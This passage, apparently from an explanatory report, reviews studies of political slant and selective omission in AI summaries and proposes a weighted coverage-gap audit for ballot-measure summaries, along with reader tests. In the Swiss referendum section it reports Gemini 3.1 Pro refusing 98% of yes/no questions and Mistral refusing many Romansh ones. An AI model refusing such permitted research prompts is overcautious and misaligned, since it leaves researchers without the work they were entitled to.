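A model can also add its own angle. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of an article about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The human summary reported only that finding, while a model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both versions can fit the facts, but the model's version adds a judgment about how serious the matter is.

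Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC news articles. A jury of three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, which could mean selective emphasis, a loaded word or an assignment of blame. An expert in framing labeled 320 summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury's agreement with these labels was 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

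The jury erred in both directions. The experts confirmed 77.8% of its "framed" verdicts, and they found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had cleared. The researchers used these two figures to correct the raw counts:

estimated rate = 0.778 × share flagged + 0.163 × share cleared

If the jury flags 60 of 100 summaries, the estimated share that are slanted is 0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163 = 53%. In the study, the rate for human-written summaries was about the same for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Smaller models often had lower rates than humans, but mainly because their writing was too garbled to convey much slant.

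The correction keeps every system's score between 16.3% and 77.8% and shrinks a 10-point difference in the jury's verdicts to about 6 points. It also assumes that the jury is equally reliable on every system. If the jury tends to mistake fluent writing for framing, the larger models will look worse than they are.

Even a perfect jury would measure only how often framing occurs, not its direction. A summary slanted for a tax increase and one slanted against it both count as framed, so a system could score high without favoring either side overall. The systems tested are also old, with GPT-4 among the most advanced.

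Alessa and colleagues used sentiment as a stand-in for framing. A model labeled 1,000 news interviews, 1,000 product reviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. Sentiment is a rough measure for political text, though. Summaries A and B of the city measure could both be labeled neutral, because each is a dry list of provisions.

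Most of these changes were mild. The earlier version of the paper, which covered four models, breaks them down by direction. In the news interviews, the tone changed from negative in the source to neutral in the summary in 9% to 13% of cases, and from neutral to negative in 7% to 9%. Reversals between positive and negative never exceeded 0.7%.

This matters for the study's most quoted result, a test of whether such changes influence people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. The researchers chose reviews whose framing had changed drastically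 in the summaries, for instance from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows how an extreme change can affect shoppers but provides little evidence about the average summary. The models were mostly small, and the only closed one was GPT-3.5.

### What training contributes

Outsiders can rarely inspect how a company trained its model, so they have to infer the effects from its behavior, such as whether it treats the same words differently depending on who said them. Peters and colleagues used model judges to check whether models praised or criticized a party's position, added loaded language, or softened the party's own language. The models passed 98% of these impartiality checks, and most of their failures were cases of softening. They softened the rhetoric of the AfD, a German far-right party, more than that of the other parties. When the researchers replaced party names with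 labels such as "Party A", GPT softened the German texts less, and the reduction was largest for the AfD. The passages were otherwise the same, so GPT must have been reacting to what it had learned about the parties. But the judges disagreed more about softening than about any other check, and nobody compared their verdicts with human ones.

*Frame In, Frame Out* found that systems with additional training on the BBC's one-sentence summaries had framing rates about 8 to 19 points lower than their base versions. Training a model on plain, consistent summaries of ballot measures might have a similar effect.

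*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models will lean when told to. Nine models summarized 1,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left, center and right. Each model wrote faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Gemini 3 Pro then judged which way each summary leaned. The table shows how often its judgment matched the lean the researchers had requested.

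| Model | Left-leaning summary | Right-leaning summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 7% |

When a model missed the requested lean, the judge usually labeled the result centrist and rarely labeled it as leaning the opposite way. Kennedy and colleagues call this center-collapse and suspect that cautious safety training causes it, though they didn't test that. Either the models were also worse at writing for the right than for the left, or the judge was worse at recognizing right-leaning text.

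The faithful summaries are more relevant to latent slant, but the evidence that they drift to the center is weaker than it looks. The judge's labels for the five commercial models' summaries matched the original articles' labels only 41% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the judge also did poorly on full articles. In a separate test on 12,000 of them, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.205, which means about 47% accuracy in a sample split equally among three labels (1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3). Like the other commercial models, it labeled too many articles centrist. Most of the apparent drift may therefore have come from the judge, and summarizing may have removed only a little of the articles' slant.

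These requests were explicit, as they were in the earlier experiment with GPT-4o's liberal and conservative histories. A voter is more likely to reveal a political leaning by accident, with a question such as "Is this another tax grab?" None of these studies tested how such questions affect summaries.

### Models with an official voting booklet

Swiss voters receive an official booklet that summarizes each referendum and gives the arguments on both sides. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the booklet texts for 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. The main test used only the booklet's opening summary, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models.

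Barmettler also had 66 models, including these eight, answer Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in. Their answers leaned left, as in most earlier questionnaire studies. According to some of the research Barmettler cites, models start near the political center and move left when developers train them to follow instructions.

A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it would vote on real referendums. On the questionnaire, the eight models tended to agree less with parties further to the right, with an average correlation of −0.77 between agreement and how far right a party was. On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with a centrist party. The models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums.

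One reason for the apparent move to the right may be that models tend to reject change, which left-wing parties recommended more often. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

The government's wording may be another reason, since the models read its summary and little else. They agreed with the government's recommendations on 48% to 89% of the votes. Barmettler attributes this to centrism, because the models that agreed with the government most also agreed about as often with the centrist party Die Mitte. DeepSeek, for example, agreed with the government on 89.1% of the votes and with Die Mitte on 88.4%. But when the figures are that close, they can't show whether a model has centrist opinions or follows the official text.

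The language of the question affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did on only half. Mistral answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. The choice of language is part of a question's wording, but citizens are unlikely to see it as asking for a point of view.

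These results are tentative because they cover only eight models. The questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums two, which exaggerates some of the differences between the two. Some models may also have memorized how the country voted. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result 97.9% of the time, though the models with enough later referendums for a comparison did about as well on those held after their release. The models were also voting rather than summarizing, and a model that would vote no on a measure might still describe it fairly.

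### Left or center

The findings of leftward slant and of centrism conflict less than they seem to, because some researchers used questionnaires to measure models' own opinions, while others studied how models summarize other people's text. When summarizing, models tend to either keep the slant of the original text or weaken it.

A summarizer can also reduce slant overall and still favor one side. Edge gave 53% of right-leaning articles a more neutral summary, but only 34% of left-leaning ones. If it summarized 100 articles of each kind, 113 of the 200 summaries would keep their slant, 66 to the left and 47 to the right. Chrome and Comet treated the two sides almost equally, so this imbalance wasn't a general feature of AI summaries.

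The evidence that summarizing weakens slant is fairly strong, since the effect appeared in three widely used browsers and across 19 topics. The evidence for a leftward lean is more mixed. The fuller coverage of left-of-center speakers, the browsers' treatment of Republicans and GPT-4o's default summaries of historical protests all suggest one, but each has another plausible explanation, and the size of the lean varies considerably between products. The search-engine study doesn't contradict these findings, because being mentioned often is different from being described favorably.

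A left-right scale may be the wrong tool for many ballot measures, because the two sides are "Yes" and "No". The city measure raises a tax on shoppers, ends one on large businesses and pays for shelter beds, so voters of either party would find it hard to place. A judge that looked for partisan lean could rate Summary A and Summary B as equally centrist, even though one helps supporters and the other helps opponents.

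Of these studies, only Barmettler's used real ballot measures, and it recorded votes. The Congressional Research Service published no separate figure for slant in its test of AI bill summaries. So there is no good estimate of how often AI summaries of ballot measures are slanted, and the rates for news articles and product reviews are a poor substitute. A measure's legal text has less slant to copy than an opinionated article, but it is often longer and harder to follow, and a model that must cut most of it has more chances to leave out something important.

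## Measuring selective emphasis in the text of a summary

Summaries A and B of the invented city measure would both get perfect scores from a typical automatic fact-checker. Such programs split a text into short claims, compare each claim with a source and report the share that the source supports. *FactReasoner* (2025), for example, instructs a language model to break a paragraph into single pieces of information without adding anything that the paragraph doesn't explicitly state. Summary A becomes three claims, about the spending, the groceries and the committee. The measure supports all three, so Summary A scores 3/3, as does Summary B. Leaving out the tax increase can't lower Summary A's score because the program checks only the claims that the summary makes.

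Human fact-checkers often apply a stricter standard. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reproduces a scale based on the ratings of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. A "True" statement on this scale is accurate and omits nothing significant. Summary A would probably rate no better than "Half true", the label for statements that leave out important details or take things out of context.

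Some tests of AI bill summaries penalize omissions but don't record which side the omissions help. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, describes a test with 3,269 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each summary with a reference summary and scores it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. Summaries A and B each leave out three of the six provisions, so they could lose the same number of points for completeness while misleading voters in opposite directions.

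*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model judge to score summaries of legislative transcripts for political neutrality, separately from coverage and factual alignment. This separate score is closer to what an auditor needs, but a neutrality score alone doesn't identify the missing fact or loaded word that lowered it, so a critic has nothing specific to check.

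### Listing and weighting the provisions

A more useful audit starts with a list of what a summary could have included. The auditor should write the list before reading any summaries, so that their contents don't influence it. Each entry gives a provision and its effect under existing law. The effect is essential because a list based only on the text of the Massachusetts tax initiative would have missed its cut to the capital gains tax.

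The auditor then weights each entry by importance and marks which side would cite it. Campaign websites, the arguments in the official voter guide and the government's fiscal analysis are all useful evidence. For the city measure, the result might look like this:

| Provision | Change from existing law | Who would cite it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sales tax | Rises from 8.0% to 8.5% for ten years | Opponents | 3 |
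| 2. Spending | New money goes to shelter beds and street cleaning | Supporters | 3 |
| 3. Flexibility | The council can move up to 30% of that money | Opponents | 2 |
| 4. Groceries | Become exempt from the sales tax | Supporters | 1 |
| 5. Oversight | A new committee reports on the spending but can't veto it | Supporters | 1 |
| 6. Business levy | A levy that raises $15 million a year ends | Opponents | 2 |

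Weights are necessary because some omissions do much more harm than others. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied group discussions among AI models. A judge decided whether the facts that survived a discussion would seriously mislead readers about a news event. Discussions that lost more facts tended to produce more misleading accounts, but the link was only moderate. Losing a caveat or condition could make the remaining facts misleading even when much of the content survived.

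The auditor then records which provisions each summary includes, in what order and in what words. This requires a rule for partial mentions. "Raises the sales tax" should count as including provision 1 even without the rates, but "changes how the city raises money" is too vague to count. A model can do most of this work by answering a yes-or-no question about each provision, as long as a person checks a sample of its answers. The auditor can then use the error rates from that sample to correct the totals, much as researchers corrected the framing rates for summaries of BBC articles.

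### Computing the coverage gap

The coverage gap is the weighted share of supporters' points that a summary includes, minus the same share for opponents' points:

coverage gap = (supporters' weight included ÷ supporters' total weight) − (opponents' weight included ÷ opponents' total weight)

It runs from +1, when a summary includes everything supporters would cite and nothing opponents would, to −1, when it does the opposite. In the table, the supporters' weights add up to 5 and the opponents' to 7. Dividing by these totals keeps a side from gaining an advantage just because it has more points on the list.

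Summary A includes provisions 2, 4 and 5, so its gap is 5/5 − 0/7 = +1. Summary B includes provisions 1, 3 and 6, so its gap is 0/5 − 7/7 = −1. A third version, Summary C, is less extreme: "The measure would raise the sales tax from 8.0% to 8.5% for ten years to pay for shelter beds and street cleaning, and let the council move up to 30% of the money to other uses." It includes provisions 1, 2 and 3, so its gap is 3/5 − 5/7 ≈ −0.11, a slight tilt toward the opponents.

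Someone else might choose different weights. The next table shows what happens to the three scores.

| Weights | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +1 | −1 | −0.11 |
| All six provisions weigh the same | +1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| The grocery exemption weighs 3 instead of 1 | +1 | −1 | −0.29 |
| The shelter and street spending weighs 6 instead of 3 | +1 | −1 | +0.04 |

Summaries A and B score as slanted under any choice of weights, because each includes all of one side's points and none of the other's. The direction of Summary C's slant depends on how much weight the shelter beds get. An auditor can therefore be confident that a very large gap shows slant, but shouldn't accuse anyone of slant over a gap of −0.11. The 24-word simplification given earlier, which mentions the tax, its purpose and the end of the levy, also scores −0.11.

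A gap close to zero doesn't prove that a summary is fair. Summary D reads: "The measure would pay for shelter beds and street cleaning, let the council move up to 30% of the money to other uses and repeal a $15 million yearly levy on large businesses." Its gap is 3/5 − 4/7 = +0.03, closer to zero than Summary C's, but Summary D never mentions the tax increase. In the formula, including the two lesser drawbacks makes up for omitting the main one. An auditor should therefore also report whether a summary leaves out any provision with the highest weight.

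### Repeating the audit

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor can learn little about the system from one summary. The auditor should collect many summaries, vary the wording of the neutral request and average the gaps. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4 across summaries, the margin of error for the average is about ±0.25 with ten summaries and about ±0.08 with 100.

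An auditor can average the gaps with their signs to measure a chatbot's overall lean, or without them to measure how lopsided its individual answers are. Suppose one chatbot produces a gap of −0.3 every time, while another alternates between −0.3 and +0.3. Both average 0.3 without the signs, but with them the first averages −0.3 and the second 0.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a separate measure for each of these faults. It applies both measures to 13 models, now old, that summarized sets of product reviews, tweets or news articles. Nearly all the models overrepresented some viewpoints or sentiments.

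The study also gives a reason not to divide a summary in proportion to its source material. In its example, two-thirds of a product's reviews are positive and mostly repeat the same two points, while the negative third make four different ones. Under a proportional rule, a summary that repeats a positive point can score better than one that covers more complaints. An inventory of a ballot measure's provisions avoids this problem because it counts each provision once, no matter how many campaign pages mention it.

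### Order, space and wording

Two summaries can include the same provisions and still leave different impressions. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measures several ways this can happen. Its 160 scenarios cover areas such as finance, health care and public policy, and each contains three true facts in favor of a decision and three against. A model summarized the six facts neutrally, then summarized them again after being told that it worked for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrollment. The table shows how much this changed five scores across 12 models and settings. Positive numbers mean a shift in the institution's favor, except for lost figures, where they mean that the summaries left out more figures.

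| Feature | How the study scored it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favorable facts included minus share of unfavorable facts | −0.004 to +0.031 |
| Space | Share of the text on favorable facts minus share on unfavorable facts | −0.028 to +0.146 |
| Order | Share of favorable–unfavorable pairs in which the favorable fact comes first | +0.035 to +0.171 |
| Lost figures | Share of the source's numbers that the summary drops | −0.005 to +0.039 |
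| Wording | Average of a judge's marks, from −1 (hurts the goal) to +1 (helps it) | +0.146 to +0.305 |

The selection score, a coverage gap with equal weights, hardly changed between the two instructions. GPT-5.4 included favorable and unfavorable facts at the same rates under both, but its wording shifted by 0.20 toward the institution's goal. An auditor who measured only the coverage gap would have missed nearly all the slant in these summaries.

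Selection probably matters more in summaries of ballot measures than it did in the study. The study's six facts averaged about ten words each, so all of them fit into roughly 60 words and there was little reason to drop any. A 100-word summary of an 11-page measure has to omit most of it. The models also had information about what the institution wanted, so the experiment doesn't measure latent slant.

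The space and order scores can show differences in emphasis that the coverage gap misses, as in Summary C. It has 8 words about the shelters and streets and 24 about the tax and the 30% rule, excluding the few words about neither. Its space score is (8 − 24)/(8 + 24) = −0.5, a much stronger tilt than the coverage gap of −0.11. Its order score is 0.5 because the spending comes after the tax but before the 30% rule. Starting the sentence with the shelter beds would raise the order score to 1 and leave the coverage gap unchanged.

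Wording is the hardest feature to score because someone has to judge it. One sign of slanted wording is a word that could be cut without losing any facts, such as "just" in Giannouris and colleagues' example of a cost described as "just $8,900". Menzner and Leidner (2026) provide a longer checklist in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, which sorts bias into 38 types based on a study of 26,464 sentences. Their taxonomy describes techniques and deliberately avoids labels such as left and right, so an auditor would still have to note which side each phrase helps. For instance, the auditor would mark "Prohibits citizens from voting" in the title of California's Proposition 39 as unfavorable to the measure, even though any good summary would include the provision it describes.

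### Tools that do part of the work

Researchers have built tools for several of these steps, mostly for news. *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that tracks the coverage of ten American publishers, from Breitbart News to The Guardian's US coverage. GPT-4o labels each article's topic, tone and political lean. For major events, the site also lists the main facts and marks which publishers reported them. A similar list of a measure's provisions, marked with the chatbots that mentioned each one, could show which chatbots had left out the business levy.

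The website's designers argue that there is no agreed truth to compare publishers with, so the site compares them with one another. That works only when the publishers differ. If every chatbot left out the levy, the grid would have no entry for it unless the auditor had added one from the measure itself. The designers also have people check whether GPT-4o's labels seem reasonable instead of labeling articles from scratch, which is quicker but may lead reviewers to accept a plausible mistake. The site's user studies, with 13 experts and 150 news consumers, tested how useful people found it, not how accurate the labels are.

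Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied misleading omissions more directly in *What's Left Unsaid?*, collecting 6,000 news previews that each consisted of a headline and a picture. A model wrote down what a person would conclude from the preview alone and then from the whole article. A preview counted as misleading if the difference substantially changed the apparent nature or implications of the event. Missing background or conditions caused 67% of the misleading cases.

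The researchers then tested models on 1,000 previews, half of them misleading. OMGuard in the table is their own detector, a small model with extra training for this task. The last column is calculated from the study's results for a more realistic setting, in which one preview in ten is misleading.

| Model | Accuracy | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right if 1 in 10 misled |
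|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 42% | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 70% | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86% | 76% | 4% | 68% |
| OMGuard | 86% | 88% | 16% | 38% |

Two detectors with the same accuracy can therefore be useful for different jobs. OMGuard misses fewer misleading previews, which suits a first screening, but most of its flags would be false alarms if misleading previews were fairly rare. Real cases would probably also be harder than the test cases, because the researchers kept only previews on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 had agreed, which removed many borderline cases.

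Newer models can usually work out what a reader will conclude from a message, but they are much worse at recognizing that an omission led to that conclusion. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, assembled 2,216 public statements that fact-checkers had investigated, mostly from politicians and social media, and sorted the misleading ones by six mechanisms. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, saw each statement and a short description of its context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. The models' descriptions of what a reader would conclude fully matched the reference answer in 84% to 97% of cases.

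Their scores for identifying omission or selective presentation ranged from 0.09 to 0.46, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. Low scores make sense because it is hard to notice a missing fact without knowing what the facts were. A ballot audit is easier in this respect because the judge can have the whole inventory. Yi's dataset has only 63 statements that aren't misleading, so it can't show how often a model would wrongly flag a fair summary. GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft the reference answers before people checked them, which may have made the answers easier for other models to match.

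Other detectors check a text against news from the same period to find missing facts. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OmiGraph, which compares a post with similar articles from the preceding days and uses a language model to suggest possible reasons for omissions. Adding OmiGraph to existing misinformation detectors raised their F1 scores by an average of 5.4 points on English and Chinese data. The paper also sorts the omissions into eight types. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of other people involved, while real news more often simplified complex issues.

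Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, had a model write out the missing fact in a short phrase. Their detector correctly classified 80.8% of the English posts and 88.3% of the Chinese ones. The English figure may be slightly too high, because the F1 scores in the same table imply an accuracy of about 79%. Without the outside articles, the detector's F1 score fell by more than four points in both languages.

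Both percentages measure how accurately the detectors classified whole posts as real news or misinformation, not how accurately they found omissions. Many of the posts presumably contained ordinary falsehoods. The short phrase is the most useful part for a ballot audit, because a person can check a claim like "The summary doesn't mention that the sales tax would rise" in seconds.

### How the definition changes the label

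Instead of using the inventory, an auditor could ask people or a model whether a summary is biased, but the answer would depend heavily on how the question defined bias. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 354 Americans and 300 news articles. The study used three definitions for each of four kinds of bias, with a short and a long version of each definition, for 24 in all. Each person rated six articles from 1 to 6, using one randomly assigned definition for each kind of bias.

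The same articles received an average language bias rating of 3.77 when bias was defined by word choice, 3.40 when it was defined by grammar that hides or highlights who did something, and 2.97 when it was defined by demeaning labels. Ratings of political bias varied much less, by at most 0.19 points between definitions. Adding explanations and examples to a definition made little difference, so what the instructions ask raters to measure matters more than how fully they describe it.

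Definitions had a stronger effect on language models than on people. For political bias, GPT-4o's average rating moved by as much as 0.76 points, four times the human figure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved by 0.40. The two models' ratings of individual articles were closely correlated (0.73 to 0.82), but correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. An auditor who used one model to check another could therefore mistake shared errors for accuracy.

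People given the same definition didn't agree very well either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.39 overall, 0.56 for political bias and 0.17 for bias in language. People should agree far more on whether a summary mentions that the business levy ends than on whether the summary is biased. An audit that uses the inventory still requires judgment, but most of it goes into assigning the weights and the sides, where critics can see it.

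### Disputes over weights and sides

Critics could still object that whoever sets the weights decides the result, and neither campaign is likely to accept weights the other has chosen. People are quick to see bias against their own side. In a 2018 British survey that Menzner and Leidner cite, 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. But 41% of left-wing respondents thought it leaned right, and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it leaned left.

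The auditor can ask both campaigns for weights and calculate the gap with each set. If the summary favors the same side under both, the campaigns' disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If the favored side changes, the auditor should say that the result depends on the weights. Publishing the inventory lets anyone who dislikes the weights replace them and redo the calculation. This measure treats equal coverage of the two sides' points as neutral, which is only one of several possible baselines.

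Assigning provisions to sides can matter even more than the weights. Large businesses might support the city measure because it ends their levy. If provision 6 moves to the supporters' side, their total weight becomes 7 and the opponents' becomes 5. Summary C and the 24-word simplification both had a gap of −0.11 before this change. Summary C's gap falls to 3/7 − 5/5 = −0.57, while the gap for the simplification, which mentions the levy, rises to 5/7 − 3/5 = +0.11, so the two summaries now lean in opposite directions.

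Sometimes the auditor should split a provision. Supporters would point out that the city measure creates an oversight committee, and opponents would point out that the committee can't veto anything, so these could be separate entries. If both sides would cite a provision for the same reason, the auditor can leave it out of the coverage gap but keep it on the list of things a good summary should mention. When nobody has organized against a measure, as happened with California's Proposition 58, the auditor has to read the law it changes to work out what opponents would cite.

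### What separate claims leave out

Splitting a summary into points also loses what the points imply together. Suppose a summary says, "The council could move up to 30% of the money to other uses, with a new oversight committee in place." Both parts are true, and the auditor would mark provisions 3 and 5 as included. But many readers would conclude that the committee must approve the transfers, when it has no power to do so. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) created test cases for this weakness from summaries of television episodes and books. In each false version, the individual claims are correct but the overall account is wrong.

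The audit therefore needs a step that checks the summary as a whole. Someone who has seen only the summary writes down what they think the measure would do, and the auditor compares that account with the inventory. If the reader wrote "no tax goes up," that would show that Summary A is misleading, and "the committee must approve transfers" would show the same about the sentence on the council. A model could write the first draft of the reader's account, since models predicted readers' conclusions well in Yi's test.

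A model can also stand in for a reader who has to make a decision. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives the example of two AI summaries of an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer. The first called the planned Golden Dome missile shield part of the company's "main new upside" and left out a warning about older programs. The second included the warning and added that nobody could yet estimate what Golden Dome was worth. A Gemini model's assessment of the company was neutral when it read the full source or the second summary, but positive when it read the first.

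That is a single case, and investors may not react as the model did. A model reader is cheap enough to run on every summary in an audit, but it could miss an implication that most voters would notice or flag one that no voter would draw.

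## Testing summaries with readers and paired prompts

An auditor can also give a summary to people instead of a model. The auditor might ask readers whether the summary seems biased, what they think the measure would do, or how they would vote. A summary can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

### Asking people whether a text is biased

*Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) examined whether California's attorneys general slanted ballot labels to suit their party, as critics had long claimed. Elmendorf and Spencer drew 90 labels at random from the 185 that attorneys general wrote between 1974 and 2010, and recruited 332 students at universities in California and Utah to rate them.

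Each student studied three measures. For each one, they read the description by the state's nonpartisan legislative analyst, which the researchers attributed to a "neutral, disinterested expert", and then looked for bias in the label. The researchers did not tell them who had written the label or whether the measure had passed. This produced 996 ratings, about 11 per label.

| Kind of bias | What the students looked for | Share of ratings that reported it |
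|---|---|---|
| Selective information | Facts included or left out in a way that could change the votes of people who know little about the measure | 57% |
| Prejudicial language | Colorful or symbolic words that could prompt an emotional vote | 35% |
| Argument | A case for or against the measure | 33% |
| Other | Any other tilt | 30% |
| At least one of these | | 74% |

The 74% figure doesn't show that three-quarters of California's labels were slanted. Students were told that the author might not have been neutral, which gave them a reason to look for faults, and any 75-word label leaves out most of a long description.

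The students' own views also affected what they reported. Those who would have voted for a measure were about 11 points less likely to report selective information than those who would have voted against it. When supporters did report it, they were about 10 points less likely to think that it favored "Yes". How a student would have voted made little difference to reports of loaded language or argument. Ratings are therefore least trustworthy for selective emphasis, which is the hardest fault to find by other means. Elmendorf and Spencer suggest that California's courts may concentrate on argument and loaded words because judges sense that their own views could bias them in the same way.

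The study found no significant evidence that attorneys general favored their own party, but it was too small to settle the question. If they had favored it, labels for conservative measures should have seemed more favorable when a Republican wrote them, and labels for liberal measures when a Democrat did. The ratings leaned that way by about 12 points, which could easily be chance, and the data could rule out only an effect larger than about 46 points. The researchers had 666 reports of bias and calculated that they would have needed about 5,100 to confirm an effect of roughly the size they saw.

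An auditor can reduce the problem of partisan raters by recruiting supporters and opponents and reporting their ratings separately. If supporters think a summary leans toward "No" and opponents think it leans toward "Yes", each group may just be seeing bias against itself. If both think it leans toward "Yes", that is much better evidence of a real slant, because the supporters are admitting that the text helps them.

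Even then, a rating measures only how a text comes across to readers. Andy Hall, who studies how people perceive slant in chatbots, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that people may see bias in an answer that gives only facts. Raters also need the full description before they start, as the students had, or they won't notice omissions.

### How Britain tests referendum questions

The UK's Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, uses interviews to test referendum questions before the vote. For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish government proposed asking, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The company that tested it interviewed 203 people in depth and held ten focus groups with another 62, according to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*.

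*Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s wording for independence referendum* (Pack, 2013) quotes the Commission's findings that participants commonly felt "Do you agree" leaned toward "Yes", and that some raised this without prompting. An unprompted complaint is better evidence than one from a student whom researchers have told to look for bias. The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the ballot used that wording. The Courier reported that John McCormick, the Electoral Commissioner for Scotland, said a referendum question must "be, and be seen to be, neutral".

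The Commission also recommended changing the question for the 2016 referendum on European Union membership. The government had proposed asking whether the United Kingdom should "remain a member of the European Union", with the answers "Yes" and "No". This wording mentioned only one of the two outcomes and paired it with "Yes", the more agreeable answer. On the Commission's advice, Parliament added "or leave the European Union" to the question and replaced "Yes" and "No" with answers that spelled out each choice.

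Both changes removed a cue without adding information about the consequences of the vote. McEwen points out in *A Question of Fairness?* that even the improved Scottish question left open what independence would entail. A ballot measure summary has to explain what the measure would do, so an auditor would need to test more than whether people feel steered. Interviews would still be useful for finding words that bother readers and for hearing them explain a measure in their own words.

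### Testing what readers believe

A belief test applies the earlier definition of a misleading summary by comparing people who have read the summary with people who have read the full measure. The auditor randomly assigns participants to the two groups and asks both the same factual questions.

Summary A of the invented city measure lists the shelter beds, the grocery exemption and the oversight committee. The next table uses invented percentages to show how the results for this summary might look.

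| False belief | Side it helps | After the full measure | After Summary A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax would go up | Supporters | 15% | 70% | +55 points |
| The committee could block spending | Supporters | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Groceries would be taxed | Opponents | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

Many people misunderstand the committee even after reading the whole measure, so only 15 of the 45 points count against the summary. Summary A also leaves slightly fewer readers mistaken about groceries. That mistake had helped opponents, while the mistakes the summary adds help supporters, so the summary is slanted as well as misleading.

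A third group that reads no summary would show where the mistakes come from. If 70% of this group also assume that no tax would go up, Summary A has failed to correct a common belief. If only 20% do, the summary has caused the mistake.

Asking "Would the sales tax rise?" gives participants a hint, so they should first describe the measure in their own words. The questions also need a "don't know" option, since readers who know they are unsure can look for more information before voting. Each campaign could propose questions, which would keep the auditor from testing only the omissions that hurt one side. The correct answers should come from the measure and existing law, not from what most readers of the full text say.

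Comparing a mediocre summary with the legal text can also make the summary look good, because people who have skimmed an 11-page amendment may know less about it than people who have read the summary. Adding a group that reads a nonpartisan analysis, like the one Elmendorf and Spencer gave their students, would set a higher standard.

A test of readers' beliefs can miss a change in emphasis. If researchers had asked Texans only what a school bond would cost them, they would have found no problem with the required sentence about property taxes, even though that sentence reduced support.

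### Testing how readers would vote

In a support test, the auditor again assigns people to different texts at random but asks how they would vote, as in ballot-wording experiments. The main obstacle is the number of people required, because a realistic summary may shift support by only a few percentage points.

For a measure with about 50% support, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

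n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the difference the auditor hopes to detect, written as a fraction. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a 3-point difference, *n* = 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 4,400.

| Difference in support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 4,400 |
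| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 100 |

The required sample size rises with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. If the Electoral Commission had split its 203 Scottish interviewees between two wordings and compared their votes, it could have reliably detected only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more.

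Belief tests usually need much smaller samples, because a bad omission changes what people know far more than how they vote. By the same kind of calculation, about 160 people per group would be enough to detect the rise from 30% to 45% in mistakes about the committee, and a few dozen readers would be enough to detect the 55-point difference on the tax.

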